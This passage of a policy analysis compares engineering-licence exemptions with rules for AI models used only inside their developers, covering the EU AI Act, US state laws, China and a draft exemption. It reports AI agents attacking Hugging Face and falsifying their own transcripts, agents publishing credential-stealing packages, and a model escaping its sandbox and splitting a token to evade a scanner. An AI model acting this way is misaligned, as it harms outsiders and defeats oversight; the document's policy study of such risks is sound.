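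Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must update the assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the company has given it new tools. This suits an internal model better than a check at release, since staff can keep adding tools and permissions for months. But the company decides which changes are material, so it could treat each of many small changes as immaterial.

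Signatories also write a detailed Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. According to Pistillo, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and how safeguards differ between the versions the company sells and those it uses. This should reveal any helpful-only version inside the company, which customers would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

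Kwon and Casper point out that the Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For purely internal models, they say, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. This doesn't fit well with their argument that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, which would make the Model Report due when internal use begins. If that argument is wrong, a company may not have to file the report or meet the other model duties for a model it never releases.

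The EU's rules on incidents are broader than California's. Kwon and Casper say the Code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's approach also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. OpenAI would therefore have had more reason to report the Hugging Face breach under the Code than under California's law, if the Act covered the models involved.

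### The nine-month model in Europe

Suppose the developer in the nine-month case follows the Code of Practice and has a research office in Dublin, whose staff start using the model in January 2027. The developer's duties depend on which interpretation is correct.

| Interpretation | Does internal use place the model on the market? | When the model duties fully apply | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
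| Strict reading of Article 2(1)(a) | No | Never | None |
| Commission's guidance | Only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights | Probably by March, when agents write training code for future products | Due at the same time |
| Pistillo's reading | Yes, once the model is part of a working system | January | Due at the same time |

The first practical problem, which arises before January, is whether a developer must notify the Commission about a model it doesn't plan to release. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, and it could learn this before training ends. The Commission's FAQ says in one place that providers must notify it when they are developing such a model, but in another it refers to models that companies are going to place on the EU market. A developer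 planning only internal use could reasonably conclude from the second description that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

If Pistillo is right, the developer must have assessed the model's risks and judged them acceptable before the Dublin staff start work. The AI Office would also receive a report on a model that the public may never hear of, which is more than any of the three American states would receive. Under the strict reading, the office might learn nothing about the model during its nine months of use.

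The research exclusion probably wouldn't help the developer. The model writes training code for products that the company intends to sell, so its purpose isn't solely scientific. The developer would have a better argument if the Dublin staff used a system built specifically for research, or if they studied only why the model behaves as it does.

When the successor reaches European customers, its Model Report must describe in general terms how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with other AI models. Because this description covers future plans, it might not mention that a retired model wrote much of the training code. But the AI Office can request technical documentation on how the company trained the successor, and a careful official might discover the older model's role there.

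Without the Dublin office, most of these duties would probably disappear, though the Act might still apply if the company used the model's output in Europe. A cautious developer could therefore deny its European staff access to the model. This would weaken the Commission's claim to oversee the model without making Europeans much safer, because a stolen copy could run anywhere and an AI agent in California could still attack a computer in Dublin.

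### China's public-service test

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without providing such a service.

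The exclusion explicitly covers use as well as development, so it applies to internal deployment much more clearly than either European research exclusion does. The nine-month model would fall outside the Measures even if its agents wrote all of the company's code. The boundary resembles the engineering licensing test of whether someone offers services to the public.

The exclusion also fits the purpose of the Measures, which is largely to control what the public sees. For example, providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. An internal coding agent poses little danger of that kind. The exclusion is much harder to justify for the risks of theft or of an agent escaping its sandbox, because neither depends on a public service.

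Later rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, apply to online services that the 2023 Measures and two older regulations already covered, so they don't extend to purely internal models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state only in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

A different set of Chinese rules does apply inside companies. Under trial measures on ethics review that took effect in December 2023, organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. The research itself triggers the review, so a company can't avoid it by keeping the result in-house. But a system that only writes training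 code may not count as operating in a setting with those risks, and the rules don't create continuing supervision designed for frontier models.

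## Which reasons for the exemption hold for internal AI use

Industry gave five main reasons for letting in-house engineers work without a licence, and each depended on a fact about factories, engineers or state licensing. A reason applies to AI only if a similar fact is true of frontier developers. Writers on internal deployment haven't made this comparison, so the parallels with engineering here are inferences. Most of the arguments about AI come from the people named.

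| Reason for the exemption | A chemical company redesigning its own plant | A frontier developer using its own model |
|---|---|---|
| No outside client | True, but neighbours are at risk | True, but the people at risk could be anywhere |
| The employer can judge the work | Often true, with established codes to judge by | Partly true, but the tests are immature |
| The employer can pay for harm | True of most accidents if the firm has insurance | True of moderate harm that victims can trace |
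| Another rule covers the danger | True if the plant holds enough of a listed chemical | True only in part |
| State licences fit the business badly | True | Mostly untrue, because AI staff need no licence |

### No outside client

Bracken, explaining Florida's law, says that states regulate design professionals when they serve the public and no federal or industry body protects public safety. An in-house engineer doesn't serve the public in this sense. The distinction made some sense when the client was often the person most exposed to a bad design, such as a building's owner who also worked there.

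The nine-month model could also harm people outside the developer, even though none of them buy it. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's client when OpenAI's agents attacked it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI described the internal model mainly responsible as "not intended for public release".

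According to LawAI, OpenAI agents also flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It isn't clear whether the agents ran on an unreleased model, but the people at risk had no part in whatever they were doing for OpenAI.

Having no client also removes a source of warnings, because outsiders can't examine the model. A chemical plant's neighbours can at least see the plant and smell a leak. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

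This reason would be much stronger for a model that ran only on machines without an outside connection and whose code never went into anything the company sold. A developer could support its claim that a model is isolated by letting outside testers try repeatedly to break the isolation. The nine-month model would still not qualify, because its agents write training code for later models.

### The employer's judgement

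A frontier developer has, in one respect, a better claim than a factory to know its own work best. A state board can call on thousands of licensed engineers who understand pressure vessels, but few people outside a handful of companies have trained a frontier model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in a policy framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

The framework nevertheless concedes that "self-assessment is not enough". It would require each large developer, including the company that proposed the framework, to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, with access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report.

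A factory's senior engineers can check a design against codes based on decades of accidents, but a frontier developer often has to invent its own tests, and the model may detect signs that it is being tested. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were also mixed, critical of the first report but in broad agreement with the second. The case for trusting developers' ratings would be stronger if outsiders who saw the same evidence usually agreed with those ratings, across many models and several companies.

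Even a company that judges the risk correctly may not act on it, which is why NSPE calls for a duty above the one to the employer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom on safety, although he believes a responsible company can lead others to improve by setting an example.

Kwon and Casper explain why the pressure may be especially strong for internal models. Protecting such a model properly might mean isolating its machines, restricting who can use it and vetting suppliers, all of which cost money and delay its use. The first company to automate its research could gain an advantage that keeps growing. By contrast, a chemical company that postpones a redesign by a month usually loses only a month of the benefit.

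A rule has to cover careless developers as well as careful ones, as the offshore regulator said of well operators in 2012. Some companies do show restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a training delay at Anthropic. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research.

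### The ability to pay

Liability protects the public only if victims can find out who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. For most accidents, paying is less of a problem than finding out who is responsible. But California counts property damage as catastrophic above $1 billion, which is two years' revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. The biggest developers could probably pay that much, but the harms that worry legislators could cost far more.

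Harm from internal AI use is usually harder to trace than a plant explosion. Hugging Face reported its breach a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If someone stole a model and did harm with it, the developer could blame the thief. A flaw that the nine-month model left in training code might not cause harm until long after the model was retired, and by then people might not connect the harm to the model. If faster research left society with less time to prepare, there might be no identifiable victim who could sue.

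In another respect, liability works better for internal AI use than for an industrial plant. The workers closest to a plant's pressure system usually can't sue their employer for negligence, but the people most exposed to an escaped AI agent are outsiders, who can sue the developer. An exemption from safety rules needn't affect their right to sue. Anthropic's framework similarly says that compliance should not in itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

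The case for relying on liability would be stronger if a court ordered a developer to pay for harm caused by an unreleased model, because that would show that victims can prove such claims. It would also be stronger if insurers agreed to cover very large losses after inspecting a company's internal controls. That would meet the condition ASME attached to its support for the engineering exemption.

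### Whether AI has a backstop

Legislators have sometimes exempted engineers without checking that another regulator existed. *Session Laws, 1967* (Maryland State Archives, 1967) reprints the old text of a Maryland statute alongside its replacement. The old text exempted a utility's engineers only for facilities that a commission regulated "in order to safeguard life, health and property". The next clause exempted manufacturers' staff in their own plants without any such condition.

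At a modern chemical plant, federal process safety rules often fill that gap. The closest AI equivalent of their chemical thresholds is the computing threshold in the American state laws. California's duties on internal use can begin before a model is released, so California already has a backstop triggered by hazard, and New York and Illinois are about to add their own.

It is a weak one, though, because the process safety standard prescribes specific reviews, whereas the state laws leave most decisions about reviews to the developer. As LawAI points out, a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly, because the state receives summaries only of the assessments the developer chose to make. California's Act also doesn't authorise the state's emergency office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

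The threshold may also miss dangerous models. According to LawAI, public data don't confirm whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. LawAI also expects smaller models to overtake today's best as training becomes more efficient. OSHA's list of chemicals similarly leaves out ammonium nitrate. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

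European rules led OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. But LawAI thinks the duty to report probably arose because the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI says the internal model couldn't have triggered the duty on its own. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. If LawAI is right, an important European safeguard still depends partly on whether a model has been released.

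California may strengthen its backstop. An executive order directs a state agency to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack, escape from controls or theft of unreleased weights when it happens, even if nobody is hurt. It also proposes giving the state the power to compel records and testimony. If California adopted these changes and also required a proper review before internal use, exempting internal models from the remaining rules would look much more like exempting an engineer at a regulated plant.

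### Fifty licences and three AI laws

According to Swenty and Swenty, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers supported the exemption in 2014, citing differences among state licensing laws. This reason hardly applies to AI staff, because the state AI laws don't require them to hold licences. The laws require the company to file documents, and the requirements are similar in California, New York and Illinois.

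Differences between state rules, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents, still make compliance somewhat harder. CSIS describes an American goal of replacing the patchwork of state rules with a federal framework. It also finds that state bills and foreign rules are converging on four measures, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. This should make it easier to write a common rule, which would solve the patchwork problem without exempting anyone.

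This argument is also weak for internal use, because an internal model matters mainly to the few states where the company has staff or data centres, while a released model may reach customers in all fifty. The argument would be stronger if many more states regulated internal use and their rules conflicted, for example if one required a developer to disclose a test result that another required it to keep confidential.

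### The cost to research

Defenders of an exemption for internal use have other arguments, which don't depend on the engineering precedent. One is that safety rules could slow developers' work, including their work on safety. A developer trains many versions of a model and learns about them by letting its staff use them, which would take longer if each version first needed an assessment and a filing. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

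The burden on developers depends heavily on what the rule requires. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research. In the nine-month case, a 90-day wait would take up about a third of the model's working life if its successor still arrived on schedule. Anthropic's 14-day wait would take up about 5%. The current state laws don't impose a fixed wait and mostly require documents and reports, which should be much less of a burden.

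Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of such waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new AI model. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

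Gould and Bostock doubt that the proposal would gain as much time as Amodei wants. They would find 126 days disappointingly short, though a developer worried about competitors could see it as dangerously long. The estimate depends on a forecast of technology that doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't measure the harm to ordinary research. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of the much lighter reporting duties, so the reply that developers can easily afford them is plausible but unproven.

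The reply to worries about foreign competition is weaker. If one country slows its developers and another doesn't, the careful country may lose its lead without making the world much safer. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Until such coordination exists, foreign competition is a good reason to keep any mandatory wait short, but a much weaker reason to drop a duty to report an escaped agent.

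### Trade secrets

Competitors can learn a good deal about a released model by buying access and testing it. An internal model may be valuable because nobody else knows what it can do. If its developer has to describe the model, its uses and its weaknesses to several government offices, competitors could learn from a leak which research direction works, and thieves could learn which files to steal. A seller of finished products may not face the same risk.

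Kwon and Casper accept that these interests are legitimate, but note that banking, pharmaceuticals and other industries with valuable secrets still show them to regulators under confidentiality rules. California already keeps its internal-use summaries out of the public records system. Anthropic's framework would let developers remove trade secrets from public documents. It would also bar evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential information, but otherwise leave them free to criticise. Confidentiality therefore seems a better argument for limiting who sees the information than for withholding it from everyone.

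This reply assumes that the recipient can keep a secret, but a small state office may be unable to protect one from a foreign intelligence service. Kwon and Casper concede that trusted intermediaries would need secure buildings and expert staff, which are hard to establish. Confidentiality can also defeat part of the purpose of disclosure. Because of Anthropic's redactions, for example, outsiders had to take much of METR's conclusion about faster research on trust.

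### Testing and use

Testing a model is hard to distinguish from using it. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move gradually from experiments to work the company depends on, without a clear moment of deployment. Staff may also adapt one model into several variants that develop separately. A rule for internal use might therefore cover ordinary research, or a company could avoid the rule by calling everything a test.

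Developers do draw such lines for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. It calls for sandboxes during research, and for alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. This shows that the distinction can work inside a company, but the company can change its categories whenever they become inconvenient, while a legal definition has to hold up when lawyers look for ways around it.

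*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that works without defining internal use. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Further training of the same checkpoint wouldn't count as use, and the auditor could permit early use in an emergency.

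This rule is clearer than "extensively", but it still depends on what counts as safety testing. A developer could argue that the best way to test a coding agent is to let it write real code. The rule also permits the kind of activity that led to the Hugging Face breach, which began as a test of the models' hacking ability. Any exemption for testing would need conditions on how the developer contains the model.

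Kwon and Casper suggest looking at how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the use accurately. They also mention a limit on the total computing power used to run the model. An auditor could check that more easily, though a model could do serious damage while using very little computing power.

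An alternative to delaying internal use is to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such a cap as about as good as a delay, or slightly better. A cap wouldn't require separating testing a model from using it, but it would require separating capabilities research from safety research, which could be just as hard.

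The line between testing and use matters less for duties that respond to an event. A company can report that an agent broke into somebody else's computer without first deciding whether the agent was being tested or doing work. The objection that this line is hard to draw is therefore strong against a rule that delays internal use, but weak against requirements to report incidents and protect model weights.

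### Waiting until release

If most models reach customers within months, a regulator could save effort by waiting to examine the version the public will use, after the developer has fixed early faults. It wouldn't have to follow dozens of experimental versions that the company will soon discard. Before release, the model would have a limited number of users, all known to the company. This argument is convincing for ordinary faults such as offensive answers or bad medical advice, because they do most of their harm when customers use the model.

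This reason is weak for theft or escape, which can happen before release, and it fails for a model that the company never releases. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to stay inside the companies that develop them, possibly for as long as they are used. A check on such a model's successor may not find every fault the successor inherited from it.

Using a METR chart, Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a benchmark index between late February and late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a smaller group may have had it earlier. The gap in test scores shows that release checks come late, but not that the internal models did any harm in the meantime.

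Brinton would allow developers to use only publicly released models for internal research. Release checks would then cover every model that helps to build another, which would remove much of the objection. But the rule could also give a company that wants to use a powerful model in its research a new reason to release it to everybody. A developer might reasonably prefer to keep such a model in-house under strict supervision, as OpenAI did for a time with Voice Engine.

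Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months, covering all the models a developer serves to outsiders and any internal models that are substantially riskier. A model used internally for nine months would therefore appear in at least one report if the developer judged it substantially riskier than its public models. However, the framework, which appeared a month before the Hugging Face breach, has the same narrow rule as California on reporting loss of control, and probably would not have required a report of the breach.

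### The limits of the analogy

An engineering licence qualifies an individual person, while the AI safety rules apply to a company or a model. Exempting internal models from these rules would be most like excusing a chemical plant from process safety rules because it uses the chemicals it makes, which the industrial exemption has never done.

Somebody could therefore consistently support the industrial exemption and oppose an exemption for internal AI use. An engineer might think that employers are good judges of their staff and still want a review before anyone raises the pressure in a vessel. Conversely, a critic of the industrial exemption might support one for internal AI use because they think AI rules are too immature to apply before release, but that view would have to rest on the problems of AI regulation rather than on anything in the engineering laws.

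It is also unclear whether the model corresponds to the equipment or the engineer in this analogy. An internal model that attacks another company's computers resembles hazardous equipment that the developer failed to contain, but the same model resembles the unlicensed engineer when it writes training code for the next model, because it does design work that somebody else may or may not check. Process safety law is a useful comparison for the equipment, but it provides little guidance on who should be responsible for the code.

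Physical plants are also easier to assess than AI models. A pressure system's layout stays the same until someone changes it, and a relief valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A model's abilities can change when staff give it a new tool, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their own records. A review that would be adequate for a plant may therefore be too infrequent for a model, or may rely too much on records the model produces.

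Legislators' treatment of dangerous in-house engineering partly supports the analogy. A contributor to ENR who reviewed many states' licensing laws thought that legislatures had arguably limited the exemption whenever they understood a danger to public health or safety. Virginia's safety condition and the Massachusetts law on gas work fit that description, but California's exemption fits poorly because it lets even unlicensed consultants work on dangerous systems.

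## Licensing engineers, firms or models, and the conditions of an exemption

A government that wanted to control the internal use of AI could license the people who build models, regulate the companies that employ them, or approve the models. Engineering law relies mainly on licensing people, although British Columbia also requires permits for firms.

### Licensing the people

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma, makes a detailed case for licensing AI engineers, developing an idea from Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023). Under the proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, preferably from a federal board. The profession would write technical and ethical standards, and tribunals could suspend or revoke the licences of engineers who broke them. People harmed by an AI system could sue its engineers for malpractice.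 Courts would compare the engineer's work with accepted professional practice, so an engineer who had followed a respectable minority view wouldn't be liable just because the system failed.

Sharma wants licences to give engineers power as well as skill. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice, and she thinks a licensed AI engineer could refuse a dangerous deadline for the same reason. NSPE makes the same argument for a duty that ranks above an engineer's duty to their employer.

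Sharma also applies the idea of the engineer's seal to AI. After walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, a committee of civil engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of its structural elements. Sharma would make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all the work behind it, from the training data to the safety tests.

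However, she would leave research laboratories outside licensing because they "are not building systems for public consumption". She compares them to physicians who study treatments in a laboratory but don't practise medicine, and she accepts that their work may need some other regulation. Her reason resembles industry's old argument that in-house engineers have no outside client. Read literally, her exemption would let unlicensed engineers build and run the nine-month model, because nobody outside the company uses it.

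Sharma's medical comparison also supports a stricter reading. A hospital that gave an experimental drug to its own sick employees would be practising medicine, even with no outside patients. By the same logic, a developer that uses a model in its own work is no longer only doing research. Sharma would let the licensing board define AI engineering, so the board would have to decide whether such internal use counts.

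Even on the literal reading, a licence would affect the nine-month model indirectly. Its successor is a commercial product, so the engineer who approved the successor would be responsible for the training code, including code the unreleased model wrote. She would have a strong reason to check that code, but her duty would not address a theft or an escaped agent in the meantime.

NSPE's position depends on danger rather than sale. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the standards of PE licensure. An internal agent that can attack other people's computers would probably have such an impact, but the effect of one that only writes training code might be too indirect. NSPE's policy guide *Emerging Technology* would put PEs in responsible charge of critical parts of the work. It would also have a PE or another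 qualified third party verify a demonstration of safe operation before a technology's "launch". If launch means release, that check would come too late for internal use.

Both proposals need agreed standards. Sharma reports that another law professor, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is new. She replies that licensing would force the field to mature. But her example of good standards, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, took thousands of experts six years to develop. An AI standard that took as long would describe models that developers had retired years earlier.

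### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should mainly regulate each large developer as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer's duties would extend to all its risky activities.

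Many of the dangers don't come from a single model. A thief might steal a training method, or a company might quietly abolish its safety oversight committee. One model might be a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model in the same company has that knowledge, so the two are more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also give the example of a developer using a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the staff and other systems involved.

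AI companies have been compared to banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it goes on sale because of something its maker does, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A model used only inside its developer is more like the financial product, because its risk can change whenever staff give it another tool.

A spending test would also cover companies that the state laws' revenue test leaves out. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would be covered in any year it spent over $1 billion on research, even if it sold nothing. A developer might try to avoid the test by dividing its spending among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for common control. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers.

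Entity-based regulation determines who has duties, but not what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open requirements ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. An intermediate requirement could be a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

Two other proposals also apply to companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Developers that keep everything in-house have no customers, so few of them would have reason to volunteer. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that the executive branch is considering, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Membership wouldn't depend on releasing a model. This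 organisation would be the closest AI equivalent of an engineering board, and its critics fear that the industry would control it, as critics of engineering boards do.

### Approving the model

Requiring approval for models is the most direct control, and Congress has shown interest in it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If such a rule covered internal use, a regulator would have to examine a model before the developer's staff began working with it.

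The model may change after it is assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessed version, although no single change looked important. Companies change released models less freely because customers need stable versions.

Tests before use can also miss problems that a model already has. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that did things the company's existing tests hadn't captured. In one task, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website. In another, a security scanner blocked it from using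 a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

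A regulator relying on OpenAI's original tests might well have approved this model. It helped that few people could use the model, somebody was watching it, and the company could stop it. This is a good argument for a permission that can be narrowed or suspended, and Kwon and Casper likewise suggest continuous records and inspections. But safeguards on staff use don't protect anyone when the company tests a model without them. A day after publishing its account, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test with some safeguards disabled.

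### What should trigger the rules

Existing laws identify frontier models by the computing power used in training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this figure is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold spares small developers. Training compute also tracks ability well among models of the same type.

That link is weakening. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Such models do better when given more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, will become less effective as developers rely less on that stage.

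A fixed threshold may also cover too many models over time. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed California's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants a federal centre to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this approach gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because their duties would begin when they found one.

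A law on internal use also has to define when that use becomes subject to it. A functional trigger depends on what the model does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems. This trigger applies even if customers can use the same model, so a company couldn't avoid it by releasing a version to the public.

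Kwon and Casper's alternative is to limit the total computing power a company uses to run the model. This limit is easier to check, but a harmless internal chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave could exceed it.

### A draft exemption

Suppose a law required government approval before anyone, including the developer, used a frontier model for real work. A limited exemption could let developers skip approval for internal use if they met five conditions. They would still have to report incidents and protect model weights, just as plant safety rules still apply to an exempt engineer's work. The draft below is only an illustration that combines ideas from the engineering laws and the AI proposals.

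| Condition | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions apply from the model's first privileged task, or once all its versions together have used a set amount of computing power, whichever comes first |
| Notice | The developer notifies a regulator by that day, after any significant change and at least every 90 days; a final notice lists where the model's work remains in use |
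| Responsible person | A named employee with the power to stop the model signs every notice |
| Limits on access | Access expands in stages; staff get helpful-only versions for a limited time; the developer keeps logs for a year after retiring the model |
| Loss of the exemption | A serious incident suspends it for that model; a knowing misstatement ends it for a year for every model under the same control |

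The trigger's main drawback is that it covers much ordinary research, since even a small group's experiments count as AI research. A developer might evade it by saying that the model was only being tested. The computing limit would restrict how long the developer could use that excuse. The limit has to count all versions of the model together, because a developer could otherwise move the work to a smaller copy trained to imitate the original.

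Charnock and colleagues suggest four priorities for the notice: how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it has, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system, including a list of every internal model, but they didn't estimate the cost. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting details about insider threats in a confidential annex to reduce the risk of leaks.

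Notice on the first day matters because some models now spend less time in-house than GPT-4 did. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. A six-week period of internal use could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

A developer could evade the notice requirement by calling each change insignificant or by writing vague notices. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks verification problems make AI development fundamentally harder to police than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. METR examined four companies' internal models, so developers can let outsiders check, but those companies had agreed to it.

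The responsible person's role combines the PE's responsible charge with Ball and Ramakrishnan's chief risk officer. This requirement would cause delays, especially if few qualified people will accept the job or those who do become overcautious. A company could evade it by appointing somebody junior, or somebody too busy to look closely, like the licensed supervisor at Columbia Gas. Kwon and Casper suggest making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent internal systems, which would discourage lying but not inattention. The responsible person would also need protection from dismissal, because she is unlikely to use her power to stop a model if she expects to be fired for it.

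Companies already have examples of access limits to copy. A survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists possible safeguards, including time-limited access to helpful-only models for staff with a legitimate research need, and logs kept for at least 30 days. Thirty days is too short for the nine-month model, because its mistakes might surface only after it is retired. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for safety tests before using Mythos Preview widely.

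These limits slow research, and detailed logs are worth stealing. Staff could get around the limits by sharing accounts, and managers could undermine them by approving every request. The model might also evade them, as OpenAI's model did by dividing the token, so the company would have to monitor whole sequences of actions.

A company that lost the exemption could still use its models internally, but it would need approval for each one. Texas bars some engineers from its exemption for ten years, a penalty so severe for an AI developer that a regulator might never impose it. Even a one-year penalty could discourage staff from investigating or recording problems, so the draft limits the penalty to knowing misstatements. Because a company might move its models to a new subsidiary, the penalty also covers companies under common control. Detecting a false notice is a harder problem, and would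 probably depend on an employee coming forward.

### The nine-month model under the draft

In January, thirty researchers start using the model for AI research. Because AI research is a privileged task, the first notice is due the same day, and nobody has to decide whether the use is extensive. If the draft relied on computing power alone, such a small group might not reach the limit until agents started working in large numbers.

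When agents begin writing training code in February, the developer must send a second notice giving the share of code that experts review. Some of the code gets very little review, and an accurate notice would show this, but the developer would keep its exemption because the draft sets no minimum share. A regulator alarmed by the figure would need a further power to suspend the exemption, and the more freely it could use that power, the closer the scheme would come to requiring approval.

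If the notice falsely stated that experts had reviewed everything, and the responsible person knew the statement was false, the developer would lose the exemption for a year. The penalty would also cover the successor model, and staff would have to stop using both models until the regulator approved them. For a company racing to improve its models, that is probably a greater threat than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

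Suppose that in April an agent escapes its sandbox and posts results on a public website, as OpenAI's model did. If that counts as a serious incident, work with the model stops. The draft would need a rule for who can restart it. OpenAI made that decision itself, which is quick, but a company losing research time has a strong reason to decide that the problem is solved. Giving the decision to the regulator would be safer, but the wait might use up a large part of the model's remaining useful life.

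Even if no incident occurred, the developer would send at least five notices: one in January, one in February, two more at 90-day intervals, and one when it retires the model in September. The last would list the parts of the training code that the old model wrote, for whoever reviews its successor. None of the notices would stop a thief from copying the weights, and the reviewer might still lack the time to check all the listed code.
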